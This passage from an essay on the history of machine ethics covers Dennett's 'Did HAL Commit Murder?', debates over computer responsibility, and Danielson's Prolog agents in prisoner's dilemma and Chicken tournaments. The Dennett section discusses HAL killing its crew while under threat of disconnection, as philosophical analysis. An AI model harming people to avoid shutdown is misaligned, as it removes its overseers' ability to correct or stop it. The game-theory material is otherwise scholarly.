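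LaChat suspected that no hierarchy of principles could do justice to moral choice, and that a self-conscious AI might accept no programming and learn its own rules by trial and error. LaChat gave one example suggesting that a program could have something like Ross's perception. A physician reputed to be one of the world's best diagnosticians regarded his method as intuition, but with a good deal of prodding from a programmer he was able to break it down into logical steps. The example is weaker than it looks, because a programmer can check a diagnosis against what turns out to be wrong with the patient but has no comparable way to check whether the robot should have told the daughter.

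### Can a computer answer for what it does?

If a machine makes moral decisions, the machine itself becomes a possible answer to Waldrop's question about who is responsible for the results. The philosopher William Bechtel had defended a version of this answer in 1985, in *Attributing Responsibility to Computer Systems*. He started from Daniel Dennett's idea of an intentional system, which is anything whose behaviour people can predict and explain by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Harris (2022) shows in *The History of AI Rights Research* that Dennett had recommended the idea in 1971 partly because it is easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is conscious or morally responsible. But Bechtel used a modified version of the idea to argue that computers can have intentions, and so could be responsible for the decisions they intend.

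Dennett discussed the question at length in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett 1996), an essay on the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The draft begins with a newspaper report of a malfunctioning robot arm that crushed a repairman in a Japanese factory. Nobody would call that murder, because murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind. In law, *mens rea* does not require guilty feelings; a purpose and the relevant beliefs can be enough. Dennett thought many existing programs already had simple versions of both.

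Dennett's example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had just beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match. Dennett credited Deep Blue with the win, not its chief designer, who had not found the winning moves and, he thought, would not have dared to play some of them. We can congratulate the designer too, as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers when he wins.

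Dennett held that moral responsibility requires far more than deserving credit for a chess game. An agent must be able to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so that it can notice and criticize how it thinks. It must also know enough about human life to understand what injury and benefit are. Deep Blue showed little sign of the first ability. It avoided searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers had built that in. HAL, as the film and novel portray it, meets both conditions.

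Dennett then considered whether the excuses people accept from one another could apply to HAL. HAL might have gone mad under the strain of the mission, or its training might have amounted to brainwashing, so that it could no longer respond to reasons. Or it might have acted under duress, since the crew were about to disconnect it. Dennett would have told a jury that disconnecting HAL was assault rather than murder, because the crew could have restored its memory. If HAL didn't know this, its trainers might be to blame for not telling it. Such excuses make sense only for something that could be guilty, so the essay works as an argument that a machine could be guilty.

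Others denied that computers could be morally responsible. J. W. Snapper agreed in 1985 that computers can choose deliberately, but thought they could not be morally responsible for their choices because they could not have the right attitude to them, such as regret. Dennett's remark about guilty feelings is a good answer if the issue is criminal law, but a weaker one if it is morality, because an agent that could never regret anything does seem to lack something. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn concluded in 1992 that computers have no real intentions to be responsible for. They followed the philosopher John Searle, who argues that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them.

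A more practical objection is that holding machines responsible lets people escape blame. Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), lists it among the standard reasons for denying machines moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why people are strongly tempted to blame the computer. The computer is often the most immediate cause of the harm, while its designers may be far away. It may also have replaced a person who was held responsible for mistakes. And if people assume that only one party can be responsible, they stop looking for others once they have blamed the computer.

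The objection fails logically because that assumption is false. John Ladd, who thought it "anthropomorphic nonsense" to call a system morally responsible, also insisted that one person's responsibility does not cancel another's. Bechtel similarly said that even if people were not responsible for a computer's own decisions, they would still be responsible for preparing it to take responsibility. A hospital that bought a care robot and never checked how it handled refusals would be at fault whether or not the robot was also responsible.

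The objection is much stronger as a prediction about how companies will behave. A hospital defending a lawsuit has a strong incentive to say that the robot decided. Snapper's own proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in a note, deals with this better than the philosophical replies do. He wanted computers to carry something like malpractice insurance, so that a court could find a computer liable in a civil case and the insurance would pay the victim. Premiums would rise after bad decisions, so the people paying them would want a better machine. Because the scheme relies on those people's incentives, Snapper could propose it while denying that computers are morally responsible.

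### Who coined "machine ethics"?

Waldrop's article contains the earliest known use of the phrase. The issue is dated 15 March 1987 on its contents page (AI Magazine, 1987). McCulloch and Good had already written about ethical robots and ethical machines, but Waldrop's phrase refers to the study of such machines.

Credit for machine ethics has often gone to later figures. The philosopher David Gunkel reports that Michael Anderson credited the term to J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who wrote an essay on ethics for machines in 2000. The interviewers in *Towards Moral Machines* call Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson the originators of machine ethics, and Michael says the two conceived the idea at the turn of the century.

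Hall cannot have been the first to use the phrase, because Waldrop's article is thirteen years older. Waldrop may not have been the first either, since "machine" and "ethics" are common words and an earlier text may have combined them. If Anderson meant only that he knew the term from Hall, he could still be right.

Waldrop suggested in 1987 that a study of "machine ethics" might be needed, but the Andersons made the phrase the name of a field, and later researchers who call their field machine ethics are following the Andersons' usage. The Andersons, with Chris Armen, used the phrase in the titles of a 2004 paper and the 2005 symposium, and in 2007 Anderson and Anderson introduced the subject in *AI Magazine*. Their 2011 anthology also distinguishes machine ethics from computer ethics, which Waldrop had not done. His suggestion about goal hierarchies is machine ethics in their sense, but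 his questions about delegation and accountability are not.

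## How did Danielson's artificial moral agents work?

In *Artificial Morality*, the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson asked whether an agent that cares only about its own interests has any reason to accept moral limits. To find out, Danielson built moral robots, which were short computer programs that only chose moves in games, and ran them against amoral competitors in a tournament. If the moral programs scored better on a measure that a selfish agent already accepts, then a selfish agent would have a reason to become moral.

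Danielson called this a "fundamental" justification of morality because it does not rely on any moral concept. He assumed selfishness because it makes cooperation hardest to justify, but he did not claim that people are selfish. He argued against the standard theory of rational choice, which in his view "makes morality irrational by definition" (quoted in *Rational Choice for Machines*, a 1997 critical notice of the book). If being rational means choosing without constraint, nobody could have a rational ground for constraint, and there would be no point in running experiments.

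Hegde, Agarwal and Rao, in *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, credit Danielson with coining the term "artificial morality". He was using it well before the book came out. Danielson (1988), in *The Visible Hand of Morality*, cites a work in progress under that title and offers readers a tutorial with working programs by email. "Artificial" describes both the agents, which are programs, and morality itself, which the book argues people made. The legal philosopher Lothar Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, thought the phrase too elegant for Danielson's narrow use and proposed that, like "artificial life", it should cover any rules of conduct that compete and develop inside a computer. Later writers went further and used it as another name for machine ethics.

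### The prisoner's dilemma

Danielson's main test was the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can confess or keep quiet. The same structure appears whenever two people make a bargain that nobody will enforce, and Philipps credits the philosopher David Gauthier with pointing this out in 1969.

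Suppose two strangers agree to swap goods by post and will never deal with each other again. Each can send their parcel (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The table gives the payoffs, with the first trader's number first.

| | Second trader cooperates | Second trader defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First trader cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First trader defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first trader gets one point more by defecting, whatever the second does. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the second trader sends the parcel, and 1 instead of 0 if the second trader keeps it. The second trader can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if they had kept the bargain.

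One remedy is to change the payoffs. If a court fines every defector more than one point, cooperating becomes the better move whatever the other trader does. This is roughly how Thomas Hobbes justified the state in *Leviathan* (1651), and it leaves the traders as selfish as before. Danielson complained that economists always looked for such institutions to replace morality. He wanted to know whether changing the agents could produce cooperation without a court.

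### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Gauthier had argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it could. He started from a character in *Leviathan* called the Foole, as *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) explains. The Foole willingly makes bargains but sees no reason to keep one when breaking it would benefit him more. Hobbes replied that people who find out what the Foole is like will stop making bargains with him. Gauthier built his theory on that reply, asking which disposition benefits a person rather than which act benefits them most once the other side has kept its part of the bargain.

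Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer makes whichever move gives it the best outcome, given what the other side does. A constrained maximizer keeps to a mutually beneficial arrangement as long as it expects the other side to do the same. Otherwise, it acts like a straightforward maximizer. Gauthier did not think the constrained maximizer was any less rational. *Morals by Convention* describes such an agent, in a quoted phrase, as one that "reasons in a different way".

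The advantage depends on being able to tell the two types apart. In an early version of his theory, Gauthier in effect assumed that everyone could do this perfectly. After the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out the assumption, Gauthier instead treated people as "translucent", meaning that others can usually, but not always, see their dispositions. He then worked out how reliable this recognition has to be for the advantage to hold.

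Put the payoffs on a scale where exploiting someone is worth 1 and the victim gets 0. Let *c* be the value of mutual cooperation and *n* the value of mutual defection, so that 0 < *n* < *c* < 1. The argument needs three probabilities:

- ***p*** is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
- ***q*** is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognize it, while the straightforward one sees its opportunity and defects.
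- ***r*** is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Everyone can count on *n*, the payoff when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximizer gains a further *c* − *n* whenever it meets another and the recognition works, which has probability *rp*. It loses *n* whenever a straightforward maximizer exploits it, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Its expected payoff is therefore

*n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*.

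A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *n* whenever it finds a victim, which has probability *rq*, so it can expect

*n* + *rq*(1 − *n*).

Constraint pays when the constrained maximizer's total is the larger. Taking *n* from both and dividing by *rq*(*c* − *n*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n*/[*r*(*c* − *n*)].

The ratio *p*/*q* compares how often constrained maximizers recognize one another with how often cheats fool them. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term grows as constrained maximizers become rarer, because they then meet fewer partners and more agents that would exploit them.

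Dividing the traders' payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 by three makes *c* equal to 2/3 and *n* equal to 1/3, so the condition becomes *p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. If half the population is constrained, *p* has to be more than three times *q*. Suppose constrained maximizers cooperate in two thirds of their meetings with one another and are exploited in one fifth of their meetings with straightforward maximizers. The ratio is then 10/3, just above the required 3. On the traders' original scale, constrained maximizers average 1.23 points and straightforward ones 1.20.

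The margin is small and depends on the population. With the same powers of recognition, a newcomer does better as a straightforward maximizer if fewer than three in seven agents are constrained.

The formula also omits accidental exploitation, in which one constrained maximizer recognizes another but is itself mistaken for a cheat, so it cooperates while the other defects. Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this case to the model but finds a more serious fault. Gauthier's argument treats the rest of the population as fixed, so it suits one rational agent joining a group of simple rule-followers, but not two rational agents who each take the other into account when choosing a disposition.

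In the figures above, constraint earns an average of 1.67 points against a constrained maximizer, while straightforward maximizing earns 1.40. Against a straightforward maximizer, constraint earns 0.80 and straightforward maximizing earns 1.00. Each agent does best by matching the other's type, so under the theory, constraint is the better choice only for someone who already expects it in others.

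Danielson programmed the case of perfect recognition, in which *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. This removes most of the difficulty, because nobody exploits a constrained maximizer. On the traders' scale, a constrained maximizer averages 1 + *r* and a straightforward maximizer averages 1, so the constrained maximizer does better as long as there is another like it to meet.

### One round, with the programs open

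Many readers in 1992 would have thought that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had already solved the prisoner's dilemma by computer. Axelrod had invited specialists to submit programs, each of which played the game repeatedly against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, was the simplest program in the competition, and it won both this tournament and a second, larger one. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Philipps reports that Danielson admitted to spending the "better part of a weekend" on a strategy to beat it, without success.

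He nevertheless denied that tit for tat is moral. Over ten rounds against it, an agent that always defects gets 3 points once and 1 point nine times, a total of 12, while an agent that always cooperates gets 20. A thoroughly selfish player who knows the opponent's strategy will therefore cooperate. Like the fine in the court example, the threat of lower scores in later rounds gives the player a selfish reason to cooperate without changing the player's motives. If both sides know which round is the last, a straightforward maximizer will defect in that round and finish with 21 points, whereas a constrained maximizer who expects to be facing another will still cooperate.

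Danielson also used this reasoning against Gauthier. Gauthier had written that, without a cooperative arrangement, it would be irrational for Joanna to run any risk to save Jonathan from the sharks in the lagoon. Danielson objected that the two will keep dealing with each other, so reciprocity applies to them if it applies anywhere, and Joanna may have a selfish reason to jump in.

Studying moral constraint requires games with no future rounds, so Danielson's tournament games have a single round. He remarked that "if one-shot games did not exist, moral theorists would need to invent them". Later descriptions sometimes miss this point. Hegde and colleagues say that he introduced moral agents to improve performance in games like the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which is Axelrod's version. *Morals by Convention* describes even Gauthier's constrained maximizer as giving up a little now for long-term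 gains, which would make it hard to distinguish from a patient egoist.

Philipps accepted the single-round game but objected to excluding tit for tat from morality, because he thought reciprocity was one of morality's biological roots. For example, some large predatory fish let small fish clean their teeth at one place but would eat them anywhere else. Neither species can recognize the other, but both recognize the place. Calling the big fish moral seems odd, and Philipps suggested "proto-morality" for cases like this. Much of the disagreement is about what the word "moral" should cover. Danielson's narrower use has the advantage of picking out the one kind of cooperation that self-interest seems unable to explain.

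A selfish agent has no reason to cooperate in a single round with a partner it knows nothing about. Danielson therefore made the game transparent, so each player can read the other's strategy before moving. This would spoil the game in ordinary game theory, but it poses his moral question more sharply, because an agent that can see its partner is going to cooperate has to choose between cooperating in return and defecting for the extra point.

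Because transparency let a program inspect its opponent, Danielson also didn't have to assume anything about how rational the opponent was. Some philosophers had argued that two equally rational players must reason alike, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and will choose to cooperate because that is better for both. Danielson thought Gauthier might be relying too heavily on equal rationality, which he called a "suspiciously moral assumption".

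### The four agents

Danielson wrote his agents in Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic. A Prolog program is a list of facts and rules. A rule has the form "A is true if B is true". When someone asks whether A is true, the computer looks for a rule about A and tries to prove B. Danielson said that Prolog came remarkably close to "that philosophical dream, the automatic argument testing machine". Since the agents are lists of rules, one agent can consult another agent's rules.

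Four agents carry most of the argument:

- **The unconditional cooperator** cooperates with everyone.
- **The straightforward maximizer** takes the move with the best payoff for itself, which in this game means that it always defects.
- **The conditional cooperator** cooperates with all who will cooperate with it. Danielson modelled it on Gauthier's constrained maximizer.
- **The reciprocal cooperator** cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own. This one is Danielson's addition to Gauthier.

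A straightforward maximizer treats the other player's move as given and defects, because defecting earns one point more against any given move. A conditional cooperator can read this in the maximizer's program, so it defects too. The maximizer then gets 1 point, though it could have had 2 by cooperating. Hobbes's Foole likewise loses the bargain because of the way he decides.

Philipps explains the difference between the two conditional types by comparing them to merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, though it doesn't give goods away. The reciprocal cooperator charges a fair price only to customers who bargain for it. Danielson thought Gauthier's agent was not fully rational in this respect, because a selfish agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner who will cooperate whatever happens.

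A small tournament, invented here for illustration and not taken from Danielson's data, shows how the gap lowers an agent's earnings. Each agent plays one round against each of the four types, including a copy of itself, and reads the others correctly. Each row shows what the agent on the left earns.

| | Unconditional | Maximizer | Conditional | Reciprocal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
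| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Both conditional types beat the maximizer, which is what Gauthier wanted to show. The maximizer scores 3 points against the unconditional cooperator but only 1 against every other agent, including a copy of itself. The reciprocal cooperator also scores 3 against the unconditional cooperator, and it cooperates with the conditional types.

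Without the games against copies, the reciprocal cooperator would still lead with 6, but the conditional cooperator and the maximizer would tie at 5. Playing a copy represents living among others of one's own kind, where a cooperative disposition gains most of its advantage.

Without the unconditional cooperator, the reciprocal cooperator and the conditional cooperator each score 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the maximizer scores 3. The first two tie because they behave identically towards every remaining agent. The reciprocal cooperator's earlier lead came entirely from the one extra point it took from an agent that would never defend itself. Gauthier called such an agent a "moral monster".

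Adding unconditional cooperators has the opposite effect. With three of them, the reciprocal cooperator scores 14, the maximizer 12 and the conditional cooperator 11, so Gauthier's agent now scores lower than the selfish one. The exact totals mean little because they depend on which other agents are entered. The reciprocal cooperator's two-point lead over the maximizer is more stable, since the two treat unconditional cooperators alike and differ only towards the conditional types.

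Danielson said he owed the reciprocal strategy to the game theorist Nigel Howard, who had studied strategies that respond to other strategies. One player can commit to a policy for responding to the other's move. There are two possible moves and two possible responses to each, which makes four policies. The table shows what the other player earns against each.

| Policy | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting | Better move |
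|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Do the same as the other player | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 3 | Defect |

Cooperating is the better choice only against a player whose policy is to do the same as the agent, cooperating if it cooperates and defecting if it defects. The last column is the reciprocal cooperator's rule. An agent can therefore arrive at this rule by maximizing its payoff, provided that it treats the other player's policy, rather than the other player's move, as fixed. This is a strong argument for calling the rule rational, but it is much less obvious whether the rule is also moral.

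### Agents that wait for each other

The conditional cooperator is easy to define in English. Written directly as Prolog rules, where ":-" means "if", two of them look like this:

```
cooperates(al, X)    :- cooperates(X, al).
cooperates(betty, X) :- cooperates(X, betty).
```

Al cooperates with anyone who cooperates with him, and Betty cooperates with anyone who cooperates with her. To determine whether Al cooperates with Betty, the computer has to find out whether Betty cooperates with Al, which depends on whether Al cooperates with Betty. The computer repeats this loop until it runs out of memory or somebody stops it. Philosophers call this the coherence problem.

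The problem is in the rule, not in Prolog. Al and Betty both follow the rule if they both cooperate or if they both defect, so the rule doesn't determine which will happen. Other pairings are worse. If Al does whatever Betty does, and Betty does the opposite of whatever Al does, no pair of moves fits both rules. A philosopher can write that conditional cooperators will cooperate with each other without noticing that the definition doesn't guarantee it, but running the program exposes the gap the first time. People with Guarini's reflexive motive hope for this kind of breakdown.

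Game theorists had seen the difficulty before. Rapoport, who devised tit for tat, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1967 that if both players simply choose conditional strategies, a referee cannot always work out the result. His example was two players who each pick the move they expect from the other. Howard had avoided this problem by building the game in steps. One player chooses among the four policies in the table above. The other chooses a response to each of those four, which gives 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, possible strategies. Only one player responds to the other's whole policy, so there is no loop.

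Danielson did not want that solution. He agreed with the philosopher Jon Elster, who had objected to treating the players differently, and he wanted a rule that both could follow at once. His answer uses a Prolog command called "clause", which looks up a rule in a program without running it. In slightly tidied form, the version in the notes to his 1988 article is:

```
cooperates(al, X)    :- sc(X, al).
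cooperates(betty, X) :- sc(X, betty).
sc(I, J)             :- clause(cooperates(I, J), sc(J, I)).
```

The letters "sc" stand for "selfsame cooperation". Al now cooperates with Betty if Betty is a selfsame cooperator towards Al. To check this, the computer looks in Betty's program for a rule that makes her cooperation with Al depend on Al's being a selfsame cooperator towards her. It finds that rule, so Al cooperates. The computer stops after a single lookup because it doesn't have to work out what Betty will do. Betty's decision about Al works the same way. Danielson said he also had runnable versions of the article's other strategies, and he took the fact that they ran as proof that they were coherent.

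The drawback of this solution is that selfsame cooperators cooperate only with agents whose programs contain the same condition. Al defects against an unconditional cooperator, whose program contains no such condition, and against an ordinary conditional cooperator, whose program contains a different one. The conditional cooperator then defects too. Both agents are designed to cooperate under some conditions, but each gets 1 point instead of the 2 it would have received from mutual cooperation. If a selfsame cooperator replaces the reciprocal cooperator in the illustrative tournament, the selfsame cooperator scores 7, while the conditional cooperator drops to 6 and ties with the maximizer.

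Danielson noted a similarly strict view from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who had argued that a social contract is stable only if its members also treat anyone who fails to punish defectors as a defector. But this strictness departs from Gauthier, whose agent should cooperate with anyone willing to cooperate, however that willingness is written down. Selfsame cooperation shows that at least one conditional rule is coherent, but it doesn't show that the rule Gauthier described is.

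Paul Viminitz (1996), in *No Place to Hide*, was sympathetic to the larger project. He credited Gauthier with having convinced many philosophers that morality is a set of strategic responses to situations like the prisoner's dilemma, and he summed up Danielson's contribution as the finding that nice guys finish first, though not necessarily the nicest ones. But he criticized the project's foundations, examining Danielson's answer to the coherence problem together with another by the philosopher Richmond Campbell. His title suggests that he thought neither answer succeeded.

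One weakness of the code is that the lookup compares the wording of rules rather than what they do. If Betty's programmer had called her test "match" instead of "sc", without changing what it did, Al would not have recognized it and would have defected. Agents that all use Danielson's wording can cooperate, but agents programmed independently might never do so.

A programmer can also fool the lookup. Prolog tries an agent's rules in order, and a rule can make it give up at once. Suppose a third agent, Eve, has such a rule at the top of her program and, below it, a copy of Al's rule with her own name in it. When Al inspects Eve's program, he finds the copy and cooperates. When Eve's program runs, Prolog gives up before reaching the copy, and she defects. Eve gets 3 and Al gets 0, even though every program is open to inspection.

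Danielson expected problems like this. In 1988 he wrote that his claim to have solved the prisoner's dilemma had "yet to be tested against the unexpected deviousness" of a tournament, and he asked readers who wanted to enter one to contact him.

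## What did Danielson's experiments show?

In Danielson's tournaments, programs that followed some moral constraint outscored the straightforward maximizer, which followed none. This supported his claim that it can be rational to be moral. But the reciprocal cooperator also beat Gauthier's conditional cooperator by defecting against unconditional cooperators, and many people would hesitate to call that moral.

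Before he favoured the reciprocal cooperator, Danielson had argued for a version of conditional cooperation, writing about Axelrod's repeated game in 1986. Two years later, in the notes to *The Visible Hand of Morality*, he admitted some ignorance on the point and called for empirical work like Axelrod's tournaments.

### The "moral monster"

According to Philipps, Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". When it trades parcels with someone who always sends the goods, it cheats them by keeping its own parcel.

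Danielson took the mark of morality to be "impartial self-constraint", a phrase that the critic Bruce Elder (1993) quotes in an unpublished review of the book. The reciprocal cooperator constrains itself by giving up the extra point it could take from a partner who has agreed to cooperate. But it does this only for partners who would otherwise defect, so the partners it treats worst are those who would cooperate even if it defected.

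Danielson argued that sparing unconditional cooperators harms everyone else, because it also sustains the straightforward maximizers that exploit them. He could have answered instead that he had promised to show only what is rational.

The parcel traders' payoffs show how this works. The figures here are an illustration, not Danielson's data. Suppose that everyone meets everyone else and reads them correctly, and that successful types become more common. Let *u* be the share of unconditional cooperators, *m* the share of maximizers and *c* the share of conditional cooperators. The average scores are:

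- **Unconditional cooperator:** 2(*u* + *c*)
- **Maximizer:** 1 + 2*u*
- **Conditional cooperator:** 2(*u* + *c*) + *m*

The conditional cooperator beats the maximizer only if *c* is larger than *u*. Even if the maximizers die out, *u* can later rise above *c*. The two cooperative types then both score 2 in every meeting, so the unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. Once they are more than half the population, a newly arrived maximizer will outscore everyone.

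Now replace the conditional cooperators with reciprocal ones, whose share is *r*:

- **Unconditional cooperator:** 2*u*
- **Maximizer:** 1 + 2*u*
- **Reciprocal cooperator:** 1 + 2*u* + *r*

The reciprocal cooperator now beats the maximizer in any mixture, and the maximizer always beats the unconditional cooperator by one point. The unconditional cooperators disappear, which leaves the maximizers with nobody to exploit, and the reciprocal cooperators end up cooperating with one another. Danielson's argument is therefore sound as a prediction, at least under these assumptions.

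Philipps answered it with the example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve. He credited the example to Gauthier's *Moral Artifice* (1988), a reply to three reviewers of *Morals by Agreement*, including Danielson. Philipps then applied the same reasoning to neo-Nazis who attack asylum seekers, where it would mean getting rid of the asylum seekers. He thought a state that considered itself bound by such reasoning would have given up as a moral entity.

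This is a good objection to calling the outcome moral, but its force depends on how the unconditional cooperators disappear. Rabbits die, but a trader who has lost a few parcels can start checking who they are trading with, and Danielson's book recommended that agents test and copy one another's principles. If the types spread by copying, the victims become reciprocal cooperators without anyone being eliminated.

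Philipps describes a defence of this kind, which Jeremy Bentham made of usury in the late eighteenth century. In Philipps's summary, usurers are like pike among carp, because they shake people out of their sluggishness and teach them to look after themselves. The argument was influential enough in Germany that the original criminal code of 1871 did not mention usury, though legislators soon changed that. The defence is weak because some people cannot learn to be wary. A confused patient who trusts every care robot will keep trusting them after being exploited, so nobody learns anything from the exploitation.

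Philipps also doubted that the reciprocal cooperator is always the more rational agent, because bargaining takes time. He cited the sociologist Max Weber's observation that American department stores prospered by offering everyone the lowest feasible price, which left no reason to haggle. In the previous section's illustrative tournament, the reciprocal cooperator beat the conditional cooperator 8 points to 7 over four games. It would lose that lead if finding out whether a partner can safely be cheated lowered its score by more than a quarter of a point per game.

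### Chicken

Danielson insisted that a second game, Chicken, matters as much as the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Philipps describes, two teenagers drive straight at each other, and the first to swerve loses face. Swerving counts as cooperating and driving on as defecting.

Game theorists use four letters for the possible results. T, for temptation, is what a player gets for defecting while the other cooperates. R is the reward when both cooperate, P is the penalty when both defect, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. The order of preference in each game is:

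- **Prisoner's dilemma:** T > R > P > S
- **Chicken:** T > R > S > P

The games differ only in the order of the two worst outcomes. In Chicken, the worst result is for both players to defect, which in the original game probably means death.

Philipps gives a more ordinary example. Two Dutch farmers have fields behind the same dike, and a storm is coming. If both work on the dike, it holds and neither loses much time. If only one does, the dike still holds, but that farmer loses a lot of time while the neighbour benefits. If neither does, both farms flood. The table below scores the results from 3 down to 0, with the first farmer's number first.

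| | Second farmer works | Second farmer stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **First farmer works** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **First farmer stays home** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A farmer does better to stay home if the neighbour is known to be working, and to work if the neighbour is known to be staying home. The profitable rule is to be tough with soft players and soft with tough ones, and Philipps called someone who follows it a bully. The bully is the straightforward maximizer again, who takes the best payoff against the other player's move. That means always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and bullying in Chicken.

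Gauthier's rule does badly here, because someone who cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors will let the dike break rather than work for a lazy neighbour. Philipps called this type "the righteous" and compared it to a driver who enters a junction on a green light despite seeing another car coming.

The reciprocal cooperator's reasoning also gives a different result in Chicken. Danielson's agent picks the best response to the other player's policy rather than to a single move. The same calculation for both games gives:

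| The other player's policy | Best move in the prisoner's dilemma | Best move in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Do the same as the agent | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Do the opposite | Defect | Defect |
| Always defect | Defect | Cooperate |

The middle column shows the reciprocal cooperator. Philipps called the player in the right-hand column a "second degree bully" because it is also tough with ordinary bullies, who back down. He noticed that the two players' rules differ only in the last row. So the reasoning that Danielson defended as moral produces a more sophisticated bully when the two lowest payoffs are swapped.

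Philipps tentatively concluded that legislators may have more reason to intervene in situations that resemble Chicken than in those that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, because fewer ways of playing Chicken are both moral and rational. A credible promise is the best way to get someone to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but a credible threat works better in Chicken.

### Breeding rules

Philipps also proposed breeding rules with a genetic algorithm, a method that treats each candidate as a string of symbols, cuts strings apart and joins the pieces into new ones. To make this possible, he sorted rules by how many levels of the other player's thinking they take into account. At the lowest level, a player cooperates (C) or defects (D). The second level contains the four policies for responding to a move, the third contains Howard's 16 responses to those policies, and the fourth contains the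 65,536 rules for responding to those 16.

Written as responses to cooperation and defection, in that order, "always cooperate" becomes CC and "always defect" becomes DD. Cutting both strings in the middle and swapping their second halves produces CD, Gauthier's rule, and DC, the bully's rule.

The next cross has Gauthier's rule and the bully as parents. Philipps wrote them as CCDD and DDCC, with responses in the order of the table above. Cutting both strings after the first letter and exchanging the ends produces CDCC, which he expected to fail, and DCDD, which is the reciprocal cooperator. In this scheme, Danielson's agent is a cross between Gauthier's and a bully, which gives some formal support to Gauthier's insult.

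Philipps suggested that the new rules should then compete as Axelrod's programs had, but he reported no runs. He wanted people to judge the rules by moral concepts from outside the simulation, rather than by survival alone, and to breed the good ones while making sure they were robust enough to last. This is a sensible way to look for usable moral rules, but it abandons Danielson's aim of justifying morality without any moral concept.

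Philipps's scheme also allows a reply to the moral monster. One of the 65,536 rules defects against reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everyone else. A clever player could then devise a response to that rule, and so on to higher levels. Philipps suspected that rationality and morality coincide only temporarily, because a player can always move up to a level where they diverge again. He had no proof of this, and said that one would be an important philosophical insight.

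### Populations that do not settle

Danielson chose the competitors in the 1992 tournaments himself, and the result depends on who competes. His later work relied more on evolution. *Evolutionary Models of Co-operative Mechanisms*, a 1998 chapter, used genetic programming, in which a computer generates a population of programs, scores them, and builds the next generation by recombining parts of the successful ones. The designer still chooses the game and the building blocks, but no longer has to think of every strategy in advance.

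In *Competition among cooperators* (2002), Danielson turned from rules to preferences. The economist Levine had argued that neither self-interest nor simple altruism explains how people behave in bargaining experiments, because people also seem to care how altruistic the other person is. Sethi and Somanathan had shown that many kinds of reciprocal preference can survive evolution, but suspected that fewer would survive if they competed with one another. Danielson tested this suspicion in a variety of games using agent-based models, which simulate many individuals and their interactions.

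In the parcel trade, the sender of a parcel loses one point and the other trader gains two. An agent that values the other's points at a fraction *w* of its own will send the parcel if 2*w* is more than 1. A selfish agent has a *w* of zero, and an altruist has a fixed, positive one. A reciprocal agent's *w* rises when it deals with someone generous and falls when it deals with someone selfish. Reciprocal agents can differ in how generous they are at first and how strongly they react.

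The 2002 study found that reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation but did not guarantee it. In some runs the agents raced for what Danielson called the "moral high ground", and in others preferences cycled unstably. When he gave the agents reciprocal mechanisms, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others. He concluded that where reciprocity is a basic mechanism of cooperation, interaction is likely to be complex, less than optimal and resistant to change.

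The hierarchies weaken Danielson's earlier answer to Gauthier. He had argued that exploiting unconditional cooperators is justified because it deprives the maximizers of victims and leaves a society of reciprocal cooperators. If those cooperators then exploit one another, the promised benefit is smaller and exploitation no longer harms only the careless.

Mixed populations also weaken the claim that a selfish agent has a reason to become moral. In Chicken, suppose that no agent can read another and that a fraction *d* of the population always defects while the rest always cooperate. On the farmers' payoffs, a cooperator averages 2 − *d* and a defector averages 3(1 − *d*). Defectors do better than cooperators when they make up less than half the population and worse when they make up more, so the population settles at an even split, where both types average 1.5. A selfish agent choosing a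 type there has no reason to prefer the cooperative one. If all cooperated, each would get 2, but a lone defector would then get 3.

Danielson's experiments support only the conditional claim that some kinds of moral constraint benefit an agent in some populations. The agent has to know which population it is in before it can tell whether a constraint will benefit it. If the mix of strategies in the population cycles, the answer will also change with time.

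### How much depends on the set-up?

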